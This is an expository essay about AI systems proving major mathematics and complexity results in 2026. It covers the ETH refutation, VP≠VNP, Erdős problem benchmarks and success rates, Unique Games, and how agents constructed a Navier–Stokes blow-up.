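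In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch says that people really want a proof that known techniques cannot solve a problem, so that they know to look for new ones. The three barriers come close to such a proof for P versus NP, but they rule out only the methods their definitions describe.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard 3-SAT is. Trying every combination of true and false for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had reduced this to about 1.3ⁿ, or roughly 2^(0.39n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the multiplier 0.39 could not be brought arbitrarily close to zero, meaning that there is some c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst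 case.

The new algorithm takes about 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) steps, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If we ignore the constant factor hidden by the "O" and use base-2 logarithms, the multiplier of n in the exponent is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. The multiplier eventually falls below any positive number as n grows, so no c can satisfy the hypothesis.

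The algorithm has no practical use at present. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the faster version in OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search whenever the input has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Anthropic released its own refutation on the same day. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of that general design would gain anything on ordinary 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

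With the paper, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses this result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites another by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams to verify and study its proof. *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls its AI-written texts "raw research data" that experts should turn into understanding.

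#### What the refutation changes

Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive hundreds of conditional results, in which some other problem has no fast algorithm if the hypothesis is true. Those results are no longer evidence about the other problems, though many of the problems may still be hard. WIRED ran a headline saying that decades of research had become "irrelevant".

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) disagree in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, and propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. SH is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, 3-SAT has no algorithm that takes at most 2^(n^(1 − ε)) steps, up to a constant factor. The new algorithm does not contradict this, because its exponent is n divided by something that grows more slowly than any power of n. Many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis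 (ETH) survive under SH with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH implied that finding a route through every point of a flat network exactly once takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c > 0. SH still rules out algorithms that take only 2^(n^0.49) steps.

The new algorithm would still be far from proving P = NP. If n is 2¹⁰⁰, a polynomial-time algorithm that takes n³ steps would take 2³⁰⁰ steps, while the new algorithm would need about 2 to the power 8 × 10²⁹, again ignoring the constant. Brunner and colleagues list several weaker hypotheses that researchers could fall back on if the Satisfiability Hypothesis failed, and all of them could also fail before anyone found a polynomial-time algorithm.

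The refutation does not even give faster algorithms for all NP-complete problems. Translating a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for problems whose solutions must form a connected network. The usual translation of such a problem with n points needs about n log n variables. The new algorithm saves a factor of only about √log n / log log n in the exponent, so the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving.

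The natural proofs barrier also remains. It depends on the assumption that some codes cannot be broken in much less than exponential time, and the new algorithm does not provide an attack nearly fast enough to disprove this.

### What complexity theorists have said since

The refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. This small change seems reasonable. The refutation weakens Gasarch's first reason, because it shows that people can fail for decades to find an algorithm that exists. It affects his second reason much less, because the new algorithm is far from polynomial time.

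A month later, on 23 November, Anthropic released a Lean-verified proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. OpenAI released another proof later that day. The problem compares two formulas for square tables of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas add up products of one number from each row and column, but some products in the determinant have a minus sign. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow enough cancellation to compute its determinant in a few thousand steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take exponential time.

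Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic proved that computing the permanent by addition and multiplication takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial. Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that both proofs seem to use an elaborate compression step followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". He thinks the diagonalization lets them avoid the natural proofs barrier. Both proofs use a more direct argument than Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni developed to attack such questions with advanced algebra and geometry.

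VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP, has been solved, but it does not settle P ≠ NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) gives the main reason. VP ≠ VNP concerns algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply and must produce the right formula for all numbers. An ordinary program can handle zeros and ones in any way, so it may have shortcuts that these circuits lack.

After the proof, Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP to 96%. He did not estimate when AI might prove it, and wrote that a proof might come the next day or in a year, and that nobody knows. In the comments on the post, the mathematician Pace Nielsen pointed to a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof.

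Fortnow is more sceptical. On 4 November he wrote that P versus NP needs new techniques which AI "won't come up with on its own", and on 3 December, after both the Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs, he told readers not to expect a solution soon. But he also said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. In 2022 he had thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of his proofs. Similarly, Gasarch expected in January 2026 that the Unique Games conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years to prove, but it was proved later that year.

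## What the lists of attempted problems show

Gasarch's forecast for the Unique Games conjecture was wrong by at least nine years, but one surprise of this kind tells us little about which problems suit AI. To find out, we need the *success rate*, the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, for different kinds of problem. If patient search explains what AI has done, its successes should cluster among problems that a single object, such as a counterexample, could settle. AI should mostly fail at problems that need new theory.

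Companies seldom publish enough to calculate their success rate on the problems they attempt. A company that announces 10 solutions may have tried 12 problems or 12,000. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint from a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not".

### The Erdős problems

The Erdős problems on Bloom's website suited early models well. A typical one takes a sentence or two to state, and volunteers had already written hundreds of the statements in Lean. The problems also vary widely in difficulty. According to Bloom, many of those that AI solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. The solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. These cases fit the search view, since the problems only needed somebody willing to try them.

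Some of the problems had already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that the model had only found existing answers on the internet. Tao's public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems includes failures, but only those that someone has reported.

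Tsoukalas and colleagues avoided this difficulty by running an agent on all 353 Erdős statements in a public Lean collection. It settled nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. The answer to one of the other three depends on what "density" means. The agent refuted one reading and proved a second, while a third is still open.

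### Sixty-eight hard problems with equal budgets

Bloom makes an exception for three of the Erdős problems that AI had solved by August 2026, including the unit distance conjecture. All three were famous, and mathematicians had published many partial results on them. He then tried to pick out the remaining problems whose solutions would matter as much. With Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, he turned them into a benchmark of 68 conjectures.

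An agent has to prove or refute each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access, though it can consult an offline library of 476,000 papers. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable settled none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra many more times, with larger budgets and different settings. These runs brought the number of conjectures it had solved to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra made 20 attempts at those five, and 14 succeeded, including all six at one problem and all four at another. It also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and every attempt failed. If each of those attempts had had a 2% chance of success, the chance of 172 failures would have been only about 3%. So Astra could solve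 a few of the problems fairly reliably and had almost no chance with most of the rest, as we should expect if one model's attempts share blind spots.

A newer model seems to have made more difference than extra attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI did not work under the benchmark's limits and may have tried each problem many times.

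Having to write proofs in Lean also lowers the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof that could cite a deep theorem, but the Lean version had to prove that theorem from first principles.

Two of Astra's solutions show that knowing a result is a disproof tells you little about the work involved. In 1931, Erdős asked about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The obvious choice is to keep doubling, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is smaller. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Doubling gives a fraction of 1/2, and the best earlier construction gave about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like.

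Refuting this conjecture required an argument that produces an endless sequence of sets, because any single set gives a fraction above zero. Astra built the sets from square tables of fractions whose determinants shrink towards zero. It succeeded in the original benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the result towards the score because it cost $405.

The other example concerns infinite networks that are almost two-colourable. Suppose that any n points can be coloured with two colours, so that linked points always differ, after removing at most f(n) of the links among them. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that the whole network might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if f grows slowly enough. It removed links in stages until two colours were enough, then put them back while controlling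 where the third colour appeared. Adamczewski and Bloom class this as a disproof by counterexample. The counterexample is the function f, but to show that it works, Astra had to prove that three colours are enough for every network that satisfies the condition.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. At least half are general theorems, including one that settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture. In the plane, the conjecture concerns convex shapes whose centre of mass is a point of a square grid, with no other grid point inside. Mathematicians already knew that such a shape has an area of at most 4.5 grid squares, and Astra found the maximum in every dimension. Other results are closer to what the search view predicts, such as the construction of a "non-sofic" group, a kind of object nobody had known to exist.

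OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens used to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The number theorist Frank Calegari raised the same concern the day after the release, in a blog post titled "Look at everything that OpenAI failed to prove!" Three weeks later, in *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), he passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions".

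If the rumour is true, the success rate was about 2%. If failures cost as much as successes, the whole effort cost about $100,000. Calegari did not know how well informed the source was, though the number was within the range he expected. A reader of his blog had heard that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results, in which case 2% is too low.

Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success but had not spent a lot on each, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

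One of the ten results makes another new link between existing fields. It extends work by Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, on games in which two separated players share quantum states and try to give matching answers. If the players can't be certain of winning a single round, their chance of winning n rounds played at once should shrink exponentially as n grows. Yuen proved a slower rate of decrease in 2016. A month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it made little progress. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that Astra's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in other fields probably know.

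### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it said it had given its unreleased model, a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and that another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

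Reports disagree about the number of papers because OpenAI kept revising the release. It first posted 722 manuscripts and soon removed three because of a sign error. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that Lean had checked 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts. The widely quoted figure of 42% comes from this ratio, so it is not a share of the 372 problems. Within four days another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. They also note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

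The computing cost was small. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If failures used as much computation as successes, 4,000 attempts would have cost $400,000 to $4 million. By comparison, OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes alone, with 10,000 agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

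So most of the October results did not need a huge number of separate runs, though each run could be long. Leech and colleagues estimate the average at between 1 million and 20 million tokens. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

The results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the success rate among them was 18%, twice the overall rate. OpenAI may have preferred to publish its most striking results, which would exaggerate the difference. But if most of these problems required new theory that AI could not supply, we would expect their success rate to be well below average.

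### Unique Games

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games conjecture in 2002. Suppose we have many unknowns, each a whole number from 0 to k − 1, and a list of conditions such as x − y = 1, where only remainders after division by k count. If k is 5, any two of the conditions x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and z − x = 2 can hold together, but all three cannot, because the left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 4.

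If some choice of values satisfies every condition, it is easy to find. You guess one of the k possible values for one unknown, and the conditions then fix the others one after another. If that leads to a contradiction, you try the next value, so each connected group of unknowns takes at most k guesses. But if even 1% of the conditions are wrong, one of them can make every value you work out after it wrong. Khot conjectured that for any small ε, if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell a list in which almost all the conditions can hold together (a share of at least 1 − ε) from one in which almost none can (at most ε). NP-hard means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

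The conjecture matters because it implies limits on approximation. In the Max Cut problem, for instance, you divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture has similar consequences for many other optimization problems.

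Researchers usually prove such limits by turning a problem they know to be hard into one with the required form. To do this, they store values in a code. The standard code for this, the long code, records a number from 1 to k by listing the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about it. That takes eight answers if k is 3 and more than a million if k is 20. A "noise test" compares the answer to one question with the answer to a slightly altered question. The two answers usually agree in a genuine record, and agree less often in a string that resembles no genuine record.

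OpenAI's proof, which has a Lean certificate, uses a code that nobody had seen before. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, was among the first to read it. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes her describing "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" that has a recursive construction. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask Astra to combine claims from different places to state the properties of the noise test. The release also proves the limits for Max Cut and related problems without relying on the conjecture.

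A new definition that makes a problem approachable is conceptual insight in the usual sense, and Litt had listed an interesting new definition among the things that would change his mind about AI. It is less clear whether the proof needed this definition, since Moshkovitz still thinks a more natural code, the half-space code, may be enough. People were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

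### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has one, x = 3 and y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no program can give the right answer for every equation. Whether a program can do so for solutions in fractions remained open. The two problems differ because an equation such as 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

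The obvious strategy was to define the whole numbers using an equation about fractions. This required a polynomial equation, with t as one of its unknowns, that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is a whole number. Adding a copy of this equation for each unknown would force the unknowns to be whole, so any question about whole-number solutions could be turned into a question about fractions. A program that answered all questions about fractions would then answer all questions about whole numbers, which no program can do. But nobody ever found a suitable equation.

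OpenAI's model proved that no program works for fractions either, in a 62-page paper that avoids defining the whole numbers in this way. The proof relies on two other new theorems from the same release, one about elliptic curves. A mistake in either theorem would leave a gap in the proof. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed.

No finite witness could have settled either this problem or Unique Games, and in that respect they resemble P versus NP.

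### Counterexamples and general proofs

Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%, so most were of some other kind. Blumberg had expected AI to find the concise counterexamples that people had missed, and Gowers had found it easier to imagine a machine getting lucky with a counterexample than finding a proof.

We can't tell whether counterexamples were harder for the model without knowing how many of the 4,000 conjectures were false. If 10% were false, and a counterexample could have refuted every false conjecture, the model found 78 out of 400, a success rate of almost 20%, compared with about 8% for the other problems. On the same assumption, if 30% were false, the rates were 6.5% for counterexamples and 10.5% for the rest. The first case would support the search view, and the second would count against it. Nobody knows the true share, since most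 of the problems are still open.

Matrix multiplication allows a cleaner comparison because one part of the problem suits search and another does not. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and researchers wanted to know the lowest possible exponent. Lowering the known exponent only requires finding a better algorithm, which is the kind of object AlphaEvolve looks for, whereas proving that the exponent can go no lower requires ruling out every better algorithm.

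The October release contained a matrix multiplication algorithm with exponent 9/4. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that on 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm can have a lower exponent. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about a billion steps by the school method, 260 million by Strassen's and 5.6 million with exponent 9/4.

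Aaronson found the second result much more shocking. He had never expected proving that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, and many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was exactly 2. AI solved the two parts in the order the search view predicts, but only seven weeks apart.

*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes another general theorem, proved earlier in November, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. If those values vary by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a substantial influence on them. This implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. A human proof announced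 in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

### Differences between fields

The search view also suggests that AI should do best in combinatorics and elementary number theory, where problems are easy to state and examples are easy to test. Problems in fields that rest on a lot of theory should take longer to solve. OpenAI has not published success rates by field, so the best evidence is what specialists noticed.

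Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from mathematicians in the days after the October release. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, found that the list contained "almost all the major open problems in my field". The model had settled a long-standing question about Thompson's group F, which Wu had tried many times with ChatGPT. It had also refuted the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture and proved the Boone–Higman conjecture. The only problem Wu named as still open was the Whitehead conjecture, which is about holes in two-dimensional shapes.

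Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures come mostly from combinatorics and number theory, and 51 of them were still open three weeks after the release. One of the 68 is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, that 4/n is always a sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x when n is greater than 2. Astra did not settle it in any of the attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom report.

Astra also failed on a question that one number could settle. Erdős asked whether any n greater than 24 has the property that m + τ(m) is at most n + 2 for every m smaller than n, where τ(m) is the number of divisors of m. The number 24 has this property. For example, 20 has six divisors, and 20 + 6 is exactly the limit of 26. A search could find a larger n, but only if one exists and is small enough to reach. None of the five conjectures that Astra did settle had a solution of this kind.

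The comparison between the two fields is rough, because Bloom chose his 68 conjectures for having resisted so much effort and Wu was giving a first impression. Still, the result is the opposite of what the search view predicts.

Some of the solutions also applied techniques far from where they originated. A favourite trick of Roman Sauer, another contributor to the same collection, is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative, though the trick had already been published.

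### Who chose the problems

A success rate depends heavily on how people chose the problems. The First Proof project, for example, used questions that mathematicians had already answered with short, unpublished proofs. In the second round, its organizers tested four AI systems, and at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

| Problems | How people chose them | Solved | Rate |
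|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second round | Contributors already had short proofs | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| OpenAI's October release | Not disclosed | 372 of about 4,000, including partial results | 9% |
| Bolzano's run | Open problems from research papers | About 200 of 3,800 | 5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős (Astra, $300 each) | Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| Erdős statements in Lean | Whatever contributors had formalized | 9 of 353 | 2.5% |
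| OpenAI's August release | Not disclosed | 10 of about 500, by rumour | 2% |

Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A harder list of problems could produce such a drop even if the model had not become weaker. Suppose a model solves half of all moderately hard problems and 5% of very hard ones. It will solve about 45% of a list in which nine tenths of the problems are moderately hard and the rest very hard, but less than 10% if those proportions are reversed.

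Epoch AI's other benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, comes closest to a list of pure search problems. Each of its 50 problems asks for a specific object or algorithm that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, mathematicians estimate that the shortest problems would take one to four weeks of full-time work and the longest three to ten years. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that the list leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially good at problems of this type.

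Failures on this benchmark are hard to interpret because the object a problem asks for may not exist. One problem amounts to refuting the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which is impossible if the conjecture is true. Epoch AI guesses that between five and 20 of the 50 problems have no solution that its checking programs could accept. In July it also removed two problems because the programs might have missed correct answers. The Erdős benchmark avoids the difficulty of nonexistent objects by accepting a proof in either direction.

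Henry Wilton, who works on several of the problems in OpenAI's October release, complained in the *Proofs and Prompts* collection that the company had not explained how it selected them or how often its attempts failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) repeats the total of about 4,000 attempted problems, but that total doesn't show what the failures had in common. The search view could still be largely right if most of the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems come from areas where mathematicians lack a theory, but it would be much harder to defend if they are spread evenly across mathematics.

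## How Navier–Stokes was solved

We can learn little from success rates about how a machine reached any one solution. We can study the Navier–Stokes solution more closely because OpenAI described its run in some detail and other mathematicians have since analyzed the proof. Ten weeks later, a second team proved a stronger result using a different method.

### The equations and the four official statements

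The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous instead of tracking its molecules. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid: ∂u/∂t is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and (u · ∇)u is the change due to the parcel moving to a place where the flow is different. On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure to low, νΔu is viscosity, or internal friction, which evens out velocity differences between neighbouring parts of the fluid, and f is any external force, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed, so as much flows into any small region as flows out.

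Most of the difficulty comes from (u · ∇)u, because it contains the velocity twice. Doubling all the speeds quadruples this term but only doubles the viscosity term, so (u · ∇)u may outweigh viscosity in fast flows. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up or singularity.

Charles Fefferman's official description for the Clay Mathematics Institute lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Under A and B, flows with no external force always stay smooth. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C concern fluid filling all of space, while B and D concern flows that repeat in identical boxes. A and C could both be true, since flows might always stay smooth without an external force and still break down under a carefully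 chosen one.

### Why energy bounds were too weak

Without an external force, a fluid's kinetic energy cannot grow, but this does not rule out infinite speeds, because a very small region can move very fast without containing much energy. If a flow solves the equations without a force, so does a copy that is ten times smaller and moves ten times faster. The copy has 100 times as much energy per unit of volume but a thousandth of the volume, so its total energy is a tenth of the original's. A fluid's motion could therefore become concentrated in ever smaller regions and reach ever higher speeds without running out of energy.

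In 2016 Terence Tao showed that this was a real obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, he replaced (u · ∇)u with an averaged version that conserves energy in the same way, and constructed a solution that blows up. Any valid proof of smoothness would therefore have had to use some finer property of the real equations that Tao's version lacks.

### Searching for a breakdown by computer

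People who suspected a breakdown searched for *self-similar* flows, an idea Jean Leray proposed in 1934. These flows keep the same shape as they shrink and speed up, so a computer only has to find one fixed shape that satisfies a related equation, instead of following a flow through time.

A computer finds such a shape only approximately, but rigorous error bounds can turn the approximation into a proof. For example, 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more, so 2 must have an exact square root between 1.414 and 1.415. For fluids, the computer tracks an upper and a lower bound through every step of the calculation, a technique called interval arithmetic. Mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Tristan Buckmaster described this method in a July 2026 talk (abstract reposted by theHigherGeometer, 2026).

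The method first worked for the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found signs of a blow-up. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved, with computer assistance, that a smooth flow in such a cylinder can break down. The cylinder's wall matters because without a boundary, as Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff" (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

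In September 2025 Google DeepMind and university mathematicians used neural networks to find families of unstable singularities, which appear only under exactly the right conditions. Ordinary simulations tend to miss them because the slightest error pushes the flow off course. According to *DeepMind's "Disproof" of Navier-Stokes*, the team trained each network to represent a candidate solution and scored it on how well it satisfied the equations. This was a guided search, and it had not produced a singularity in Navier–Stokes itself.

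The simplest search, for exactly self-similar blow-ups without a force, could not have solved the problem. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, cite theorems by Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Vladimír Šverák, and by Tai-Peng Tsai, that rule out such blow-ups under natural conditions on their size. In June 2026, Howlett reported in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* that new results pointed to "a more human path forward".

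### A route through the external force

Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years following such a path without computers. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force f out of the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a flow blows up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead set out to design a force that would make the flow blow up.

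*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) outlines their strategy. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying correction that makes it more singular but barely changes the required force. They repeat this with ever finer corrections. If the changes to the force shrink quickly enough, the infinite sum has a smooth force but a velocity that becomes singular. By 2023 they had achieved this for the Euler equations, except that the force was not completely smooth.

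Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took up the approach with the help of language models. On 7 September 2026 they announced a breakdown of the three-dimensional Euler equations with a smooth force, and similar results for two simpler fluid equations. Lean had checked their proofs. Tao wrote that mathematicians now widely expected Navier–Stokes to break down too, with or without a force, and that a proof looked feasible in the near future. OpenAI announced such a proof the next day.

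### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI gives its account of the run in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They put groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, using a new internal model they had been training since 28 August. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

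The researchers also assigned some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can break down without any external force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof as a solved analogue. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect and share each group's most useful findings.

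A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. Leech and colleagues estimated that an average result in OpenAI's October release took at most 20 million tokens, so Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many.

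Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

By this account, people contributed no mathematical steps, but they helped guide the search by deciding which problems deserved more computation and which results the agents should see. OpenAI did not report how many approaches the groups tried and abandoned, so we can't estimate how improbable the successful idea was.

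### How the construction works

OpenAI's agents proved statement C, and statement D follows from it. For any positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only within a limited region, that takes a fluid from rest to infinite speed in finite time while the fluid's energy stays bounded.

The proof uses the fact that any incompressible flow satisfies the first equation if the external force is defined as whatever the other terms leave over. The difficulty is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while this force stays smooth.

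#### The vortex

The main part of the flow is a vortex that collapses to a point at time 1. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and escapes upwards and downwards. Moving inwards makes the fluid spin faster, although viscosity carries some of the spin away.

If τ is the time remaining, the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), while its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. With h = 0.005 and constant factors ignored, the core becomes 1,000 times narrower as τ falls from 1 to one millionth. Its speed rises about 1,070-fold, but its energy falls to about 1/800 of what it was, so the energy bound does not rule out this growth in speed.

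Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, more slowly at greater distances. The agents chose this outer flow because it solves the equations exactly, so it needs no force. The core and the outer flow do not match in the ring-shaped region between them. Joining them there would take a force that becomes infinite at time 1, which the problem does not allow.

#### The pulses

The fluid's own motion provides the missing force. The construction adds rapid ripples, or pulses, to the flow in the ring. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but their effect on momentum does not, because it depends on products of velocities. Similarly, cos x averages zero over a full turn, while cos² x averages 1/2. Fluid moving outwards with extra spin carries spin outwards, and fluid moving inwards with less spin than its surroundings adds to this effect.

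The construction needs two families of pulses because it has to move momentum both around the axis and along it. Each family pushes in its own direction, with a strength that depends on the square of its amplitude and so cannot be negative. Together they can produce only pushes that lie between their two directions, so the vortex has to be shaped to need only pushes in that range. A perfectly symmetrical vortex would not amplify the pulses enough at its middle plane, so the agents gave the flow a slight upward bias.

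A tiny external force starts each pulse. The vortex amplifies the pulse because layers at different distances from the axis move at different speeds. Viscosity eventually damps the pulse out.

#### The corrections

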